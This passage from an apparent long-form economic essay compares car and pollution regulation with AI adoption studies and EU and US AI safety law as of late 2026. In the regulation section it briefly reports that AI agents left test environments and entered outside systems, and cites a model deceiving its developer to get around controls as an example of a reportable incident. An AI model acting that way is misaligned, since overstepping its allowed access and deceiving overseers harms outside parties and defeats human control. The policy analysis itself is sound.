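| Canada | 1973 | 6,706 | 2,025 | 70% |
| Great Britain | 1966 | 7,985 | 1,901 | 76% |
| France | 1972 | 18,113 | 3,963 | 78% |
| Netherlands | 1972 | 3,506 | 661 | 81% |

Nineteen of the 26 countries had their worst year for road deaths between 1970 and 1975. This clustering suggests a shared cause, such as higher oil prices or better cars, and a determinist could fairly cite it as evidence. Progress after that varied widely between countries. In the 1970s none of the 19 countries with mileage estimates had a lower death rate per kilometer than the United States, but by 2011 the United States ranked 13th. Its rate had fallen by 77 percent since 1970, compared with about 90 percent in Britain. At the British rate,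 about 15,600 Americans would have died on the road in 2011, fewer than half the actual number.

Faster growth in American driving explains little of this difference. Evans estimates that it could account for 17 percent of the gap with Britain. Canada's and Australia's populations have grown at least as fast as America's since the early 1970s, yet their road deaths fell much further. The gap later widened. According to the National Academies, deaths fell by 50 percent between 1995 and 2009 in 15 other rich countries combined, and by 19 percent in the United States.

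It is harder to say which policies made the difference. The Australian state of Victoria required people to wear seat belts in 1970, Ontario in 1976 and Britain in 1983, while no American state did so until 1984. But American deaths would have been half as high if they had followed Canada's path, and a law that cuts deaths by 5 to 9 percent can't explain a gap that large. Stricter rules in general don't explain it either. The Dutch let cyclists ride without helmets, because they think a requirement would discourage cycling, and allowed 130 kilometers an hour on motorways, with far lower limits where the danger is greater. Evans emphasizes speed enforcement and the independent road-safety institute that the Dutch government funds. The National Academies committee studied the successful countries' programs but could not verify most of their safety agencies' claims about the effects. Americans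 also drive heavier vehicles and have fewer trains and buses, so the countries differ in more than national safety policy.

The comparison is still hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth alone makes roads safe, because the United States was richer than almost all of these countries throughout the period when its road safety fell behind theirs.

### Complements that did harm

A complement can itself injure people. Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to stop engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful engines, but the lead also damaged children's brains. Its removal began because lead ruins catalytic converters, not because of this harm. Most American carmakers used the converters to meet the 1970 exhaust rules, so new cars needed unleaded fuel from the 1975 model year. Regulators then cut the permitted amount of lead sharply in 1985 and 1986 and banned leaded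 gasoline for road vehicles from 1996.

Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels Between 1976 and 1980*, found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent over that period, in step with the use of lead in gasoline. Lead from other sources, such as food cans, was also falling. To better separate the effect of gasoline, Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021), in *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, studied car racing, which was exempt from the ban on leaded gasoline. The stock-car series NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel in 2007. They found that in places near the races, leaded racing fuel had raised lead in the air, the share of children with high blood lead, and deaths among older people.

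A car is worth little without good roads, and the interstates were probably the safest roads Americans had ever driven on. But engineers ran many of them through cities, often through poor and Black neighborhoods, and by the federal government's count the program displaced more than 475,000 households. *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow 2007) uses a 1947 plan, drawn up largely to link distant cities, to predict which cities would get more highways. It estimates that each highway through a central city cut the city's population by about 18 percent. Many of those who left were better off in the suburbs. People who stayed lost neighbors, shops and tax revenue, and a record of deaths per mile shows the gain in safety but none of these losses.

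### Coal smoke and electric light

Coal-fired power stations present a harder trade-off, because the same plant could save some babies and kill others. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2016) studied American counties between 1938 and 1962, when almost no rules limited power station emissions. They compared infant deaths and house prices as plants opened and as the amount of coal burned changed from year to year. They estimate that by 1962 smoke from power stations was killing about 3,500 infants a year.

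The effect of burning more coal in local power stations depended on how many homes already had electricity. In counties where few did, burning more coal reduced infant deaths and raised house prices, plausibly because electric stoves, pumps and refrigerators reduced indoor smoke and gave families cleaner water and food. In counties where nearly every home was already connected, it increased infant deaths and lowered house prices. A rule that shut down coal plants in 1940 would therefore have increased infant deaths in some counties and reduced them in others.

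This result is in tension with the Kenyan trial, in which a connection had no measurable health benefit within 32 months. American households used far more power, and the American study also covers changes across whole counties. But that study is observational, so local industry might have raised both coal use and house prices, which could make the benefits look larger than they were.

Smokestack filters can remove much of the smoke and still leave most of the electricity, so people did not have to choose between power and cleaner air. A badly designed rule can shift harm instead of reducing it, as some job guarantees did on the docks. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, many American utilities met limits on local pollution by building taller chimneys, which carried the smoke to people downwind.

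### Wealth or law

Rising incomes may explain some of the gains in road safety and air quality, since richer people can buy safer cars and cleaner air, and may pass laws that only require what they would have done anyway. Clay, Lewis and Severnini suggest that people demand rules on smoke only once its harm clearly exceeds the benefit they see in electricity, usually after most homes have it. Fortune (2026) reports a study that found road deaths per person fell by more than 30 percent worldwide between 1990 and 2023, a period when much of the world grew richer, though crashes still kill more than 1.1 million people a year.

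Wealth can also increase road deaths by leading people to drive more. American road deaths per person peaked in 1937, at 30.8 per 100,000, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. According to PBS, the per-person rate in 1997 was almost exactly the same as in 1921, although each mile driven had become far safer and Americans had become several times richer.

To separate the effect of law from that of wealth, researchers need to compare places that were about equally rich but had different rules. *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (Chay and Greenstone, 2003) does this with American counties just over and just under the law's limit for particles in the air. Only the counties over the limit faced strict controls on industry. Between 1971 and 1972, both pollution and infant deaths fell more in those counties, and Chay and Greenstone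 estimate that the law prevented about 1,300 infant deaths in 1972. Incomes can't have diverged enough in one year to explain the difference. The estimate covers only the law's first year and leaves out what the controls cost factories and their workers.

The dates on which countries gave up leaded gasoline support the same conclusion. Japan finished in 1986, the United States in 1996 and Britain in 2000. The countries of sub-Saharan Africa, most of them very poor, had stopped selling it by 2006, after a campaign backed by the United Nations. Algeria, an oil exporter richer than most of them, did not stop until 2021. Rich countries had already made the change cheaper for everyone, since refiners knew how to make unleaded fuel and most new cars ran on it, but this does not explain why Algeria stopped later than its poorer neighbors.

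## Studies of AI in use

Evidence on AI in the workplace covers only a few years, but it is unusually detailed for software because programmers' tools record almost every change to the code. Researchers can follow a piece of work from the first line to the finished product and see where it slows down.

### Writing code and releasing it

Programmers store each project's code in a repository and save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a change is ready, they submit it as a pull request, which colleagues review before adding it to the main code. From time to time the team packages the code into a release that users can install.

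*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured these steps for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect, about half a year after adoption, of three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone.

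| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The matched developers' output had followed similar trends before adoption. Enthusiasm for a new tool doesn't explain the gains either, because a paid GitHub subscription without AI features produced only a short burst of activity.

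The drop from lines to files may mean little, since AI agents tend to write longer code for the same purpose. The drop from pull requests to releases matters more, because it shows that output stalled after developers had proposed changes, while people reviewed them, merged them and got them ready for users.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next step, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code adds nothing without extra review. At 0.25, if code and review count equally toward a finished product, doubling either one alone raises finished output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent without more review. Doubling both raises it by 100 percent, which is 58 points more than the two separate gains combined, so code and review are strong complements by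 the test in the factory example.

That estimate depends on the model, because Demirer and colleagues never observed a team that only added reviewers. Comparing the 180 percent rise in commits with the 30 percent rise in releases also overstates the loss a little. The releases figure leaves out agents that work alone, because the researchers couldn't tell which releases those agents contributed to. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent. A release can also contain more new features than before and still count as one.

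Even finished software may go unused. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. A growing share of new apps never reaches even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them.

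### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

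AI use explains at least part of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes in colleagues' output over the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times the old level at the amount of use typical in April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once, so it could reflect better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave average gains of only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result is clearly different from zero. He et al. think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

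The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not measure how much the added code was worth to customers.

Review was again under strain because the company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company coped by automating.

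| Share of pull requests | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so by this crude measure of quality, the company could largely bypass the bottleneck of human review. But developers reverse changes when someone notices a fault quickly, so the measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also can't isolate the contribution of automated review, because it reached all developers at about the same time.

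The study comes closer to isolating the effect of a different complement, the state of the existing code. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero. Both kinds of repository belonged to the same company, with the same tools and the same target. Old code seems to have held back AI much as old buildings full of shafts held back the electric motor. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the cause, but in either case the benefit depended on the existing code.

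The effect of practice is harder to judge. The heaviest AI users at the company tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing. People may get better at using AI with practice, but productive people may also use it more. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was steady for months among its earliest users, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model. The effect of autocomplete didn't grow while its model stayed the same. This suggests that better technology mattered more than practice.

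Prior programming experience may matter too. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 160,000 GitHub developers in which less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. But at the company He and colleagues studied, junior and senior engineers gained about equally.

### The cost of checking

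In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI can be wrong in ways that look right, whereas spreadsheets and search engines did not make things up. Someone accountable for the result must therefore check it, which takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this burden a "verification tax". One of his examples is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm whose court motion contained invented citations that the opposing lawyers caught.

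Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and AI drafts it in 5 minutes. A worker who needs 20 minutes to check the draft finishes in less than half the time, but one who needs 70 minutes would have been faster without AI. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent in customer support, where answers are standardized and easy to judge. He contrasts it with a randomized trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI.

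The programmers in that trial used tools from early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues find much larger gains with later ones, although they measure commits, not time per task. The best reply to Frey, however, is that AI can do some of the checking, as at He and colleagues' company, and institutions can make the rest easier. Frey accepts much of this. He calls for audit trails, records of where claims come from, and clear standards of care, and says that AI's potential will stay limited until courts, insurers and regulators catch up. The remaining disagreement is about how long that will take and how much checking people can safely hand over to AI.

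Mathematics is a useful test because an easy way to check results already existed. The program Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its own language. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by a blogger (djbinder, 2026), ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. By its count, 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

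Easy checking doesn't explain the speed, because Lean is more than ten years old and the wave came in 2026. A change in the AI models set it off. Many of the results also came without a proof that a computer could check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. About 45 percent came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, on October 18, before putting the proof into Lean the next day.

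Mathematics may still have moved ahead of fields such as medicine because its results are easier to check. But it also needs no laboratory, patients or customers, and we can't tell from the count of solved problems how much each advantage mattered. Comparing branches of mathematics that Lean covers well with those it covers poorly would be a better test. The local smoothing proof supports the reply to Frey, since translating a hard proof into Lean used to take people months or longer, though people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

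### Factories that adopted AI early

Few workplaces have anything like Lean. AI in American manufacturing was mostly machine vision and forecasting when the Census Bureau surveyed plants in 2021, before ChatGPT. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8 percent of plants used some AI. Plants that had been more productive beforehand were no more likely to use it.

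An earlier paper by the same team, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), estimates that plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had total factor productivity 1.33 percent lower, after accounting for differences in size, industry, management, equipment and other digital tools.

Better-run plants may adopt AI more readily, which would hide some of the loss. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as the container studies did with harbor depth. Their instrument was whether a plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used about 8 percent more AI. With this correction, the estimated loss grew to 44 percent. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which describes a version of the study from earlier in 2025, gives about 60 percentage points.

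The estimate deserves caution because it changed so much between drafts. McElheran and colleagues say it applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having expertise, and they don't present it as definitive. The instrument also has a weakness. Only about 12 percent of managers named expertise as a barrier, and a manager who had never seriously considered AI had no reason to name it. If plants with such managers were less productive for other reasons, the method would attribute some of the difference to AI.

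Plants that used more AI built up more unfinished stock, bought more robots and cut jobs. These are real disruptions, whereas part of the dip in the J-curve comes from investment that the statistics miss. Older plants did worst, and roughly half of their loss (nearly a third in the earlier draft) was associated with dropping management practices that had worked, such as tracking production targets. The plants may have lost output because they dropped these practices, or they may have dropped them because the changeover was going badly. The result therefore suggests that these practices complement AI, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

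Later growth was stronger at businesses that used more AI. Among younger plants, labor productivity grew about 2 percent more between 2017 and 2021 for each standard deviation of AI use. Among firms of all ages, employment grew 0.8 percent more, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that closed partly because of AI.

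The adopters that gained most were young firms, especially those with plans to grow, and firms that had already gone digital. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026), a review of research on AI in firms, similarly finds that adopters are mostly large, young and already digital, and that their average productivity gains are positive but limited. Counting adopters is difficult because the total depends on what counts as use. When American firms were asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, 7 percent said yes, but 17 percent said yes when the question covered any business function.

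Castellacci's example of co-invention shows what being digital can contribute. The accounting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of records from its own past projects. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not those records. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. The example has no comparison group, so it illustrates a complement without measuring its effect.

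The management practices that went with AI differ somewhat from those that went with computers. The people-management practices that Bloom and colleagues linked to larger gains from computers went with less use of AI in the plants McElheran and colleagues studied. Plants that monitored production more closely used more AI, as did unionized plants. These findings are about which plants adopted AI, not which profited from it, but they suggest that the best complements for computers in the 1990s may not be the best for AI.

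### Fewer openings for young workers

Robots in Germany hurt newcomers more than existing workers, while dial telephones in America hurt existing workers more. If labor institutions explain that difference, AI should hurt existing workers more than newcomers in the United States, and the reverse should be true in countries that make dismissal difficult.

So far, young workers seem to have lost the most from AI in both the United States and France, even though French law protects permanent employees far more strongly than American law does. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring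 of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, with no clear fall in total headcount.

One explanation is that AI does the tasks that companies used to give beginners. Another is that employers everywhere find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, especially while a technology spreads gradually. One study measures employment and the other measures permanent contracts, and neither compares workplaces under different labor rules.

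AI may not be the whole cause either. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effects on the labor market to be small and somewhat mixed. Esposito and Zhang may have found no link between AI exposure and job flows because industry totals would miss a shift from younger to older workers within the same industry.

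New companies may eventually hire some of the people whom established ones do not. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company. In the computer era, new companies created many jobs. American firms that existed before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs over the next 20 years, while firms that started later employed 42 percent of workers on payrolls by 1998. But many of the companies now being formed may consist of one person using AI and hire no one.

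Frey sees a longer-term danger in the decline of junior hiring. Junior lawyers and analysts become the experts who can check AI's work, so a firm that saves money by not training them will later lack people who can do this. If experienced people do get more from AI, companies may be cutting back on one of its main complements. Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others, because a trained employee can move to a competitor.

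### AI tutors and AI that does the homework

Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect (described in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week, 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

Trials of laptops in Peru and teaching software in Delhi pointed the same way before generative AI. A company may only need AI to do the work, but a school wants students to be able to do it themselves. The most important complement may therefore be how a teacher sets up the tool. A general tendency across 52 studies only suggests this. To isolate the effect of the teacher's setup, a trial would have to give students the same AI model, set to explain for some and to answer for others, and then test them all without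 it.

### Productivity in the whole economy

Frey thinks AI will be lucky to raise national productivity as much as computers did. American output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates fluctuate, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave a preliminary rate of 1.4 percent for the second quarter. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

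Longer averages are more useful. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco analysis, separates growth in output per hour from growth in total factor productivity. The figures below are in percent per year, and the last row ends in mid-2026.

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
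| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Since 2023 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but growth in total factor productivity has risen by only 0.2 points. Li attributes much of the increase in output per hour to more capital per worker and to companies working their people and equipment harder. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably has causes that began before generative AI spread. They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

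The figures so far therefore fit Frey's prediction but can't confirm his explanation. Total factor productivity would also grow slowly if checking were easy and few firms had adopted AI, or if adopters were still spending on training and redesign that the statistics don't count as investment.

Industry figures could help to separate these explanations, but they conflict. Li finds that information, finance and education, where AI use is high, contributed no more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than usual, while professional services contributed more. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The findings may differ because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well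 as its growth, or because the two analyses cover different periods. The information sector includes software publishers, and Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's gain may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it.

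## Laws and incident reports on AI safety

Most studies of AI in use measure what its users gain and leave out harm to anyone else. For cars, a set of institutions deals with such harm. Governments set standards for new cars, order recalls, investigate crashes, publish the number of deaths and license drivers, while insurers and courts settle who pays. The table shows how far the European Union and the United States had got in doing the same for AI by early December 2026.

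| Job | Law in force | Promised or planned | Enforced so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards before sale | Developers must assess risks (EU) or publish safety plans (California) | Six companies' own minimum standards, by January 31 | EU talks with developers |
| Recall | The EU can demand one | Emergency shutdown orders (California) | No recall |
| Investigation | The EU can demand documents and test models | Outside auditors, hired by December 31 | EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
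| Public data on harm | Confidential reports and a yearly summary (California) | Wider reporting (California) | The state keeps the reports secret |
| Licensing of users | None | None | None |
| Insurance and liability | Older consumer and injury law | State-approved auditors whose work counts in court (California) | Lawsuits still undecided |

### Standards written by the companies

American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards precise enough to test, such as the force a seat-belt anchor must withstand. AI law also relies on self-certification, but it lacks standards this precise.

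The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", a legal category that includes the models behind chatbots. Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Most of these companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other way, according to a guide by METR (2026), a group that tests AI models.

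California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. But no California law sets how safe a model must be before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York has a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed one.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An executive order signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The rules for these reviews are confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation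 (ARI) and its allies asked the president to publish them.

In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. In December they agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for completing the audit.

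### Recalls, investigations and agents that act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test a model, demand changes, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a company that refuses. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

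A model is easier to recall than a car if its developer runs it only on its own computers, because the developer can switch it off. But nobody can recall a model whose files people have already downloaded.

The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and will use its powers where talks are not enough. So far it has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and is assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

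Car law never had to deal with products that act on their own. A prototype car on a test track endangers few people, so car regulators could concentrate on cars that reach the showroom. AI developers, however, have disclosed that agents left test environments and entered outside systems. The AI Act similarly exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers incidents during testing, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption does apply, the EU's strongest powers would start too late for some of the harm that agents can do.

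The regulator may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Companies also have more to lose by being frank with the AI Office than with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American crashes. The Board cannot fine anyone, while the AI Office can penalize the developers that give it evidence.

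### Incident reports the public cannot read

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another safety agency within 24 hours, according to a comparison of state laws by the accounting firm KPMG. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

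KPMG's examples of critical incidents are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that comes true, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If an agent broke into another company's database and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had deceived the developer.

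The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary. The office will instead send the governor and legislature an anonymous yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and describing a security hole publicly could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents the kind of research that settled arguments about seat belt laws. Researchers could test those laws because road deaths were public by state and year, and they could not have done so with one anonymous national total.

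Even if incident reports were public, readers would need to compare them with the amount of use, just as road deaths are compared with miles driven. If AI incidents doubled, the cause could be worse models, better reporting or twice as much use. No AI law described here requires developers to publish how much people use their models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

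Where the law does not require disclosure, companies choose what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found that Google DeepMind had published no framework for reporting serious incidents. The company said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

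### Users, insurers and courts

Nobody in the EU or the United States needs a license to use a chatbot or run an AI agent. The closest substitutes are companies' age limits and controls, such as the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. From 2029, California will keep a register of people who audit AI systems, but not of people who run them.

Courts may put more pressure on AI companies than regulators do. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforces their delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps some of them plan attacks. Florida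 had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. The company replies that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants state policies that apply to every AI company.

The eight states are relying on consumer-protection law, which is much older than AI. A state can sue over a false claim that a product is safe even if no law sets a safety standard for it. A company that advertises the White House pledges and then breaks them could therefore face the same kind of suit.

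Lawsuits can lead to large settlements. Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A company would need yearly sales of $600 billion for a 3 percent fine to reach that amount. But a lawsuit comes after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot was at fault.

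Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to insure against the injuries their models cause. Car insurers had a reason to fund crash ratings because they paid for injuries, but no insurer yet has as strong a reason to test AI models. California has taken a small step with SB 813, signed in 2026, which lets companies hire state-approved auditors. An audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability in a later lawsuit, according to Moses, so a company that expects to be sued has some reason to pay for one.

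### Four years instead of fifty-eight

Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and Congress passed the first national laws on car safety 58 years later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models by August 2026, less than four years later.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Connecticut had speed limits for cars seven years before the Model T, while the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The end points also differ. The laws of 1966 soon led to design standards for every new car, whereas the EU's rules for advanced models still rely mainly on developers' own assessments. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. The same amendments set an earlier date, December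 2, for a ban on AI systems that generate sexual abuse images of children, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Rules can be poor whether they come early or late. Britain passed its red flag law before anyone knew how cars would be used, but American regulators had decades of crash records and still set some standards that did little for safety. Waiting for proof can be worse than acting early, as it was with leaded gasoline. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench a bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper presents SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use.

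The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favors light regulation, also supports starting with required transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is probably the strongest argument for an early law, since a duty to report incidents, unlike a detailed design standard, is useful even if lawmakers fail to predict the main harms. The argument is weaker if outside researchers can't read the reports.

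### Limits now or later

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state go further by setting baseline standards, requiring independent testing throughout development, and gaining the power to order an immediate shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The legislature would have to pass most of these proposals.

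The best argument for such limits is that if a developer lost control of a very powerful system, there might be no chance to write better rules afterward. Road safety, by contrast, improved because regulators could learn from thousands of separate crashes a year, none of which threatened the country. Nobody has good figures for how likely such a loss of control is, and someone who thinks it very unlikely will reasonably give more weight to the drawbacks of regulating.

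Opponents of stricter rules include the vice president, who prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Before SB 53 became law, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who wanted a lighter law, called it burdensome and "untethered to measurable standards" (quoted in Route Fifty, 2025, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*). Supporters of stricter rules also find the law vague. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and ARI wants verification added.

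Whether early rules would slow useful adoption depends on whom they burden. Frey expects businesses to hold back until courts and regulators decide who is responsible for AI's mistakes. If so, a clear rule would support adoption as well as protect against harm. A long review before every release would delay each improvement for all users. Current laws are too new to show which effect is larger.

Whether AI rules entrench large firms depends on how they treat small ones. In the EU, a €15 million fine is more than 3 percent of sales for any company that sells less than €500 million a year. A developer with sales of €50 million could in principle lose 30 percent of them, though the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. American lawmakers have tried to avoid this. The proposed FRONTIER Act would vary its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin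 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's new recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, so they carry more risk of entrenching large firms.

OpenAI asked California in August to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The law is aimed mostly at companies of OpenAI's size, so the request is hard to explain as an attempt to impose rules that smaller rivals can't afford, as critics could claim. Another possible motive is that OpenAI prefers a state law it can accept to a stricter one later.

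## Forecasts of AI's economic effects

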